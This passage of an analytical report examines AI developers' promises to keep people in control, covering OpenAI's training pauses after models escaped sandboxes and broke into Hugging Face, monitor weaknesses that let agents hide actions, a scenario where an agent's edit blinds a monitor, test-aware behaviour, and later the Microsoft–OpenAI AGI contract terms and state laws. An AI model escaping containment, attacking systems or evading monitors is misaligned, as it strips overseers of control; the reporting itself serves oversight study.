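| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
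| The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Still held back on 18 November |

OpenAI explained the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing, and that its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of them. While the largest training run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller ones under stricter controls.

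In the September incident, a model in training exploited a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had found previously unknown software flaws and other weaknesses that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training.

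### Whether the pauses show that people are in control

The pauses are arguably good evidence that OpenAI will keep its promise. The company gave up weeks of work on its most valuable models during a close race, which it later called a "real competitive cost". It also didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, though customers were waiting for it. A safety process is of little use if it never stops anything, and OpenAI's has stopped several things in a few months.

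Another reading of the same events is that the process reacts after control has failed. Both training pauses followed an escape, and the first escape became known because the victim announced it. The August repairs didn't hold for long. The second escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under what it described as new safety and security requirements.

The first reading fits OpenAI's release decisions fairly well. With both Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, the company acted on test results before any customer could be harmed. The second reading fits its training, where OpenAI discovered that its containment was too weak when a model got through it.

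When OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitoring system on, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A company can do far more about an escape if it notices within minutes rather than a week. The replay's weakness as evidence is that OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, and the next one may look different.

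OpenAI's summary of the September tests is also more guarded than it first seems. The company said that it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". Routes that are harder to exploit may still exist, and they will become easier to exploit as the agents improve.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project and reported several new weaknesses on 22 October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

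Some evidence suggests that the models themselves are behaving better. OpenAI built a test modelled on the July break-in, which gives a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of completing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But Mowshowitz says that Astra was already very good at recognising tests, sometimes without mentioning it, and a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. The improvement also doesn't seem to carry over reliably from one model to the next, since GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble staying within its authority only weeks later.

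### Overseeing research that AI carries out

OpenAI's plan to automate its research makes all of this harder. In *Research acceleration*, the company said that by its own measurements it already had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. Then, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

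OpenAI's plan to automate research complicates human control because it includes research on how to oversee AI. Models already do part of that work. They review other models' reasoning and test OpenAI's sandboxes by trying to break out of them.

Suppose Priya manages the software that monitors training runs. Its false alarms keep interrupting experiments, so she asks an AI agent to reduce them. In a week the agent proposes 300 changes. Priya has time to read only 30 properly, so she asks a second model to check the rest. False alarms fall by half. But one of the 270 changes she didn't read makes the monitor ignore long file transfers at night, because in the past these were nearly always backups. When a model later copies something it shouldn't at night, the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

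This could have happened without either of Priya's models intending harm. The change was reasonable given the records, and the second model may have approved it because it had learned from much the same records as the first. But the change would look the same to Priya if the agent did have a bad goal, and the agent was editing the monitor that might have helped her tell the difference.

She could insist on reading every change herself, but then her monitor would improve at a tenth of the speed, while agents elsewhere in the company made the next model more capable at full speed. Automated research is useful mainly because it is faster than people, and how fast people read and think limits how much of it they can check.

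There are still good reasons to automate safety research. If OpenAI automated only the work that makes models more capable, safety would certainly fall behind. In September, AI agents also found flaws in OpenAI's defences, some of which no one had found before. Such findings are easy to trust because a person can run the attack and see whether it works. But oversight also depends on things that tests can't prove, such as that a new model has no hidden goals.

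A careful company could therefore let AI do most of the searching for flaws while people still decided what counts as safe and whether to make each change to the monitors. OpenAI says that people set its priorities, which is a start, but Priya set the priority in the example and still lost track of what her monitor was doing.

People would probably lose even that role. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that developers will take humans out of the loop once humans no longer contribute to it, because competition will reward developers who do so. Jasmine Wang, another of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had written that it was "hard to overstate" how dangerous it is to speed towards AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz reproduces her post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

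### The proposal to limit superintelligence

OpenAI made its most far-reaching promise on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

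Their reason goes further than the case for staged release. They argue that even a system that wants what people want might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. This seems right, because a person who can't follow what a system is doing can still give it orders, but she can't tell whether it has carried them out well or whether she should have given different ones. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

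Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would mainly be how well models can be monitored. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If OpenAI applied the test strictly, its own results for GPT-6.2 Astra would be a reason to slow down.

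OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower number means better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on it even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

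But one model can be much harder to control than another with the same perplexity. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into computers, without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also ranks models against one another, so a limit "relative to people" would have no definite meaning until somebody decided where people belong on the scale. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and left it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

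The day after the proposal, Altman said at an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that he expected progress to speed up again in 2027. OpenAI hasn't yet said at what level it would stop, so his remarks don't contradict the proposal.

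## How the Microsoft–OpenAI contracts shaped both companies' claims

OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence requires somebody to decide when an AI system has passed a threshold. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft once required a similar decision. Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI reached AGI, so a lot of money could depend on how AGI was defined and who decided that it had been reached.

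People usually call these terms the AGI clause, although the companies changed them several times. The 2019 contract is public because it became an exhibit in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Most of what outsiders know about the 2023 terms comes from press reports, and the companies have published only short summaries of the 2025 and 2026 agreements.

### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but didn't want to shift its focus to building a product. Its solution was to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Fortune (2019) reported that the partnership would focus on AGI. Microsoft was therefore helping to fund work on AGI while getting rights only to pre-AGI technology.

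The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI had used almost the same words in its Charter. This definition describes a goal well enough, but it is hard to apply in a contract. If a system does better than people at bookkeeping, translation and programming but can't repair a boiler or comfort a child, whether it outperforms humans at most valuable work could depend on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages. It is also unclear whether a system is "highly autonomous" if a person has to check its work regularly.

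Some Microsoft executives thought at the time that the clause was "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism summarised. Microsoft agreed to it anyway because it was so far behind in AI.

Excluding AGI from the licence could have served a safety purpose. If AGI was going to be as powerful as OpenAI expected, a non-profit board might reasonably have wanted to decide who could use it without a large company already holding the rights. But the exclusion only affected who could use an AGI commercially. OpenAI could have withheld an AGI from Microsoft and still been unable to control it.

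### The profit test and the limit on Microsoft's training

By 2023 the two companies had a financial test for AGI. Willison quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, about documents that OpenAI gave to its investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

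Most of that sum was probably Microsoft's. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came up at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, gave a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. California Insider reported that the target would rise with inflation, and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025, until OpenAI met it. At 20 per cent a year alone, the target would double in about four years. If the AGI test rose with the amount OpenAI owed its investors, the contractual definition of AGI would have become harder to meet each year, even if the systems were improving.

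A second account, *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, describes two levels of AGI. OpenAI could declare the first level on its own, and Microsoft might then lose access to later technology. The second level, "sufficient AGI", required systems that could earn enough to pay Microsoft the profits it was due. Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had reached this level, and OpenAI could then license all its technology to other cloud providers. The $100 billion test probably belonged to the second level, although the two accounts don't match exactly.

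Profit is easier to measure than whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A chatbot of ordinary ability might eventually earn $100 billion by showing adverts to three billion people. A system better than people at nearly every job might not earn that much if competitors sold equally good ones and drove the price down to the cost of the electricity. Profit is an even worse measure of control, because a system that nobody could reliably switch off might still make plenty of money.

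These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare the first level early. Its executives reportedly discussed doing so based on a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer. Microsoft could have sued, and the case might have taken years. The possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI something to bargain with, even if it never meant to make one. Microsoft could also apply pressure, because it could veto any major funding decision that would dilute its stake.

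The contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own through 2030. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that it capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured by the amount of computation used to train them. He called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how capable Microsoft's own AI could become, and OpenAI had the right to enforce that limit. The limit seems to have protected OpenAI from a competitor more than it protected the public, because it didn't prevent Microsoft from selling OpenAI's models, however large they were.

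### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft (2025) announced on 11 September 2025 that it and OpenAI had signed a non-binding memorandum, "grounded in our shared commitment to safety". The binding agreement followed on 28 October, as OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft supported the change and afterwards held a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

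Under the new terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies hadn't named the panel's members, explained its criteria or defined AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* found the panel somewhat reassuring because there would be "at least some outside checks" on OpenAI and its models.

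The panel would have been better than letting OpenAI decide alone, but its published task was to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, not whether people could control it. As far as the public terms show, verifying a dangerous AGI would have had the same consequences as verifying a safe one.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Its rights to research IP, the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Research IP didn't include a model's weights, its architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning it. So once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft could have kept running and adapting OpenAI's models but would have lost its rights to the methods for making new ones.

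Two other parts of the summary sound like safety measures. Under the first, Microsoft would have rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies didn't explain what the guardrails were, who would decide whether they were appropriate, or whether Microsoft would lose access to a model if its guardrails failed. The term could refer to training a model to refuse dangerous requests or to physical security at Microsoft's data centres.

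None of the companies' public summaries makes human control a condition of Microsoft's access. The phrase about guardrails comes closest, and it may summarize a stricter requirement in the full contract. But a model could have good guardrails against helping people make weapons and still resist being shut down.

The second is a set of compute thresholds. Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay under limits on computing power. The companies described these limits as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models.

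The thresholds make sense as protection for OpenAI, which wouldn't have wanted Microsoft to use OpenAI's methods to reach AGI first. They would make little sense as a safety measure, because they applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP and were due to end when OpenAI declared AGI, just when a limit on more powerful systems might be most useful.

### The changes of 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. That day OpenAI (2026) also published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the October terms still applied. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it stayed the same. The companies still didn't publish the definition.

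The terms lasted another two months. OpenAI wanted to offer its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this could breach the Azure contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that this plan prompted the new negotiations, which Altman and Nadella reportedly conducted themselves. If so, the companies rewrote the AGI terms because of a disagreement about cloud computing rather than any advance in AI or in controlling it.

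Microsoft (2026) announced the new agreement on 27 April, and OpenAI published the same terms. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would normally still release its products first on Azure but could now sell all of them through any cloud provider.

Microsoft had been paying OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, but it no longer has to. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) put that share at 20 per cent. The total now has a cap, which the companies haven't disclosed, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

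Many commentators concluded from that last phrase that the AGI clause had ended, but the announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison wrote that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica called the phrase "an apparent reference" to it. The Decoder stated without qualification that the clause was gone, as did the technology journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed that the clause has ended.

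The inference is very strong for the payments, since the phrase refers to them directly, and fairly strong for the licence, which now has a fixed end date and no stated exception. But the announcement does not mention research IP or the compute thresholds, both of which depended on AGI under the October terms. The companies may have dropped those provisions, or kept them and seen no need to mention them.

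### What would happen if OpenAI declared AGI in 2028

The October 2025 terms require a panel to verify a declaration of AGI by OpenAI. For example, OpenAI could declare AGI on 1 January 2028 and the panel could verify it on 1 July that year.

| | 2019–2023 terms, as reported | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's later technology | Continues through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails" for models after AGI | Continues through 2032 |
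| Exclusivity | OpenAI could license to other clouds once Microsoft agreed that it had reached "sufficient AGI" | Ends with AGI, presumably on 1 July | Ended in April 2026 |
| Research IP | Unclear | Microsoft's rights end on 1 July | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Unclear | Agreement ends on 1 July, though payments may be spread over a longer period | Continues through 2030 unless OpenAI reaches the cap first |

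Under the earliest terms, the companies would probably be in court by February. OpenAI could declare the first level of AGI alone, and Microsoft could lose a great deal if it did, so Microsoft would have good reason to argue that the system wasn't AGI. OpenAI couldn't reach the second level without Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft would have little reason to give quickly.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would lose less because it would keep its licence to the models, but the panel's timing would still matter. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20 per cent of $100 billion in annual revenue, the six months of waiting would add $10 billion to what it owed. The panel's decision in July would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods two and a half years early. OpenAI would therefore want a quick decision, and Microsoft would probably propose more tests to delay it.

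The definition could also have given OpenAI, which promises to keep people in control, a financial reason to show how well its AI manages without them. If the panel used the 2019 wording, OpenAI would have to show that its system was "highly autonomous". If OpenAI required a person to approve every important step the system took, Microsoft could argue that the system wasn't highly autonomous and therefore wasn't AGI. OpenAI could strengthen its case by removing that person.

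It isn't known whether the panel would have used that wording, and it could have judged the system's capabilities rather than how OpenAI chose to run it. But under that definition, acting without people is part of the achievement, whereas in promises of human control it is usually something to limit.

Under the April 2026 agreement, declaring that a system is AGI wouldn't change any of the terms the companies have disclosed. This seems healthier, because the payments no longer give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI too early, or Microsoft a reason to deny it once it has been achieved. OpenAI could still gain publicity from a declaration. The new terms also don't reward OpenAI for waiting until a system is safe, since Microsoft's licence and OpenAI's payments end on fixed dates, regardless of what anyone has learned about control by then.

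### Why safety wasn't the test

The simplest explanation is that these were business contracts for deciding who got the money and the technology. A profit target suits that purpose because accountants can check it, and a panel helps because the companies can't agree between themselves. According to The Decoder, Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint 2025 podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI.

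A safety condition would also have been easy to abuse. Suppose the contracts had made human control a condition of access by letting Microsoft use a post-AGI model only if it could shut down every copy within a minute. If OpenAI had judged whether Microsoft's shutdown system was good enough, it could have rejected the system to keep a valuable model from a competitor. Microsoft would have been tempted to approve its own system if it had been the judge.

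That is a good reason not to let either company decide, but the October agreement already had an independent panel. The companies could have also asked the panel whether people could reliably stop the system, and made some of Microsoft's rights depend on the answer. The public terms contain no such provision. The question would have been difficult, though perhaps no more so than whether a machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

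Nadella's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial is indirect evidence of what Microsoft wanted from OpenAI, since he was discussing its board rather than the contracts. Explaining why he had proposed mostly business leaders for the board, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." According to California Insider, he was more concerned that the board should be mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up". This suggests that Microsoft, with $13 billion committed, was worried chiefly as an investor that the company would collapse.

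### How the contracts affected what the companies said

Both chief executives played down the term AGI while their companies' contract still depended on it. Nadella was dismissive about AGI milestones in a podcast in February 2025, and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. The Decoder found this ironic because so much money depended on the definition.

The contracts can explain Nadella's remarks but not Altman's. Microsoft gained if AGI came late or not at all, so Nadella had a financial reason to doubt its importance. OpenAI stood to gain from reaching AGI, so Altman had a reason to insist that the term meant something. He may simply have found it unhelpful. Later in 2025, he and Pachocki discussed OpenAI's target of an autonomous AI researcher and said they would "define what that means" when the time came, which would again leave OpenAI to decide whether it had met its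 own target.

The link between the contracts and the company's claims is much clearer at Microsoft. Suleyman announced humanist superintelligence nine days after the agreement that let Microsoft pursue AGI. He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft now had "a best-of-both environment", because it was free to pursue its own superintelligence while working closely with OpenAI.

Microsoft gained the freedom to build AGI before it promised to limit what it would build. That order doesn't show the promise was insincere, since Suleyman could hardly have announced a superintelligence team while a contract barred Microsoft from building AGI. He also said that Microsoft AI had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year. But Microsoft replaced a limit that OpenAI could enforce with limits that Microsoft wrote itself and can revise. Within a year, the company had moved from describing domain-specific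 systems to developing a general-purpose model.

Suleyman's remarks that week were less restrictive than his essay. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he said that superintelligence had to be "subservient to humans", but also that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI) and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". This is hard to reconcile with his statement to Semafor that humanist superintelligence can't have the capacity to improve itself. Perhaps he meant that people would direct each round of improvement, but he acknowledged to Axios that deciding when to let systems learn on their own was "a difficult one to manage".

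The contracts also give Microsoft a large financial interest in the kind of AI that Suleyman is wary of. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the 2026 financial year, about 70 per cent of its AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. Foley reported that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had also paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2026).

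Suleyman says nobody can yet guarantee control of a general system that keeps improving itself. If OpenAI built one, Microsoft would probably have supplied some of the computers, would gain as a large shareholder, and could hold a licence to the model through 2032. Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct wouldn't apply to another developer's model, so the company could profit from OpenAI's system while keeping every promise it has made about its own models.

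The October 2025 terms also bear on OpenAI's promise of staged release, because they counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP. Microsoft therefore had some contractual rights to models that OpenAI didn't plan to release. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was of this kind. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft ever received it, and the April terms may have ended any right to ask for it.

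But a staged release works only if the developer can decide who gets a model at each stage. If OpenAI judged an internal model too dangerous to leave its laboratory and Microsoft still had a contractual right to it, OpenAI would have to break one of its commitments, and the published terms don't specify which.

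## Which promises anyone outside the companies can enforce

Microsoft and OpenAI can take disputes over their contract to court, but the public has no contract with any of the four companies about human control. To enforce a company's promise, an outsider needs either power inside the company, such as the right to appoint its directors, or a law that makes the promise a duty. OpenAI is more subject to both kinds of enforcement than the other three companies.

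### OpenAI's Foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, whom it can also remove. Microsoft has a large stake but no such power.

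The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the change, because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both officials agreed not to object in return for undertakings. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI includes these:

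- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order measures to reduce risk. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.
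- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up its own right to appoint directors.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. None of the other three companies appears to have made a similar agreement with a public authority.

The terms have gaps. California gets notice of a change but no veto, so it might have to sue to prevent one it objects to. The Foundation can also give up its special shares. The committee's most explicit power is over releases, but the models that broke into Hugging Face weren't due for release. The committee also oversees development, so it could presumably have ordered better isolation, but only if somebody had told it about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, pointed out that nobody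 outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee.

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested delays to two models and that its questions had delayed others. However, its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

The larger weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). If the company's board defied the safety committee, the Foundation could replace it, but most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its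 values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that, but the company accepted the delay without complaint, so it doesn't show whether the Foundation could enforce one the company opposed.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026. He is the second Foundation director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, he wrote on joining that there was a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He seems unlikely to approve everything he is shown, but he has only one vote.

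### Who controls the other three companies

Zuckerberg controls Meta because his shares, most of which carry ten votes each, gave him about 61 per cent of shareholder votes in 2025. He can elect the whole board, including the independent directors whom he has asked to approve Meta's safety criteria. Those directors can refuse to approve a release, but they depend on him for their seats. Other shareholders can propose a resolution about safety, but he can defeat it alone.

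Nobody has that kind of control over Microsoft. Suleyman answers to Nadella, who answers to the board, which answers to a great many shareholders. Any of these superiors could make Suleyman keep to his Code of Conduct or tell him to abandon it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also Microsoft's own policy. Shareholders could sue if Microsoft misled them about either document and they lost money as a result, but that would compensate them without necessarily making any model easier to switch off.

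Safe Superintelligence has private investors and hasn't published their terms. Nvidia or Andreessen Horowitz may have a board seat or a veto over some decisions. If so, they would probably use it to protect their money. An investor could insist that safety stay ahead of capabilities, but the public wouldn't know whether one had, or whether Sutskever had agreed.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If such a developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up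 to $1 million for a violation. The law almost certainly covers OpenAI and Meta, and probably covers Microsoft.

The law requires a company to follow its policy but mostly lets the company decide how demanding that policy is. Suppose one developer promises that a person will review every alarm from a training run within five minutes, and another promises to review alarms every Friday. If each has an alarm on a Saturday, the first breaks its policy by responding in eight minutes, while the second complies by responding six days later. A lawyer might sensibly advise the first developer to promise less.

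OpenAI may already have done something like this. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with the same title as Microsoft's, to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it says only that the company "may" seek outside input. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the promises in this framework, but the stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework remain largely voluntary.

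SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and began during an evaluation, so OpenAI may not have had to report it.

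Part of SB 53 could apply to Safe Superintelligence even if it releases nothing, because the law covers companies based on what they train. The company has too little revenue to be required to publish a framework. But if it has trained a large enough model, it must report critical incidents and may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Its claim that safety "always remains ahead" might then be open to challenge, but would be hard to prove false because the company has never explained how it measures whether safety is ahead.

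New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law and places its main duties on the same large developers, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators first passed included a safety standard as well as a duty to publish. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Illinois's SB 315 calls for independent audits as well as published policies.

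A federal law could override all of these. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political group that was backing a Senate candidate who wants to block states from enforcing their own AI rules. OpenAI said the donation was personal.

### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring control. Since August 2025, anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce their "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

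A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Developers choose the level themselves, but the Commission can question their choice, which California cannot do under SB 53.

OpenAI and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way. Safe Superintelligence wasn't among the original signatories. The Act largely exempts research until a model reaches the market, so the company could train a superintelligence for years before the European rules applied.

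### Lawsuits over misleading promises

A company can also face legal action over a voluntary promise that misleads people. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI and its Foundation over the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

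Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, it seems to have taken an official with legal powers to get the full number.

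California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements as well as unlawful and unfair practices, and for public nuisance. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, because California argues that the testing itself endangered the public. If a court agreed, other developers would have reason to fear similar suits, including those that, like Safe Superintelligence, have made few promises and sold nothing.

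The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, plus $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled yet. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI and the Foundation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, but an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more than the penalties.

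The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, is also investigating. It opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The inquiry extends to other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, but by early December the FTC didn't appear to have announced any findings.

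### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence did not sign it.

In the one-page accord, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to ensure that they don't hack into systems. Each also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent committee of its board oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

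An auditor under the accord is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so they could pass the audit and still be too weak to keep an AI system under human control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet and work out standards among themselves.

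Auditors would also struggle to say how strong the controls should be. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. So even honest and competent auditors could find that every control worked as designed and still not know whether people could stop the model in a situation nobody had tested.

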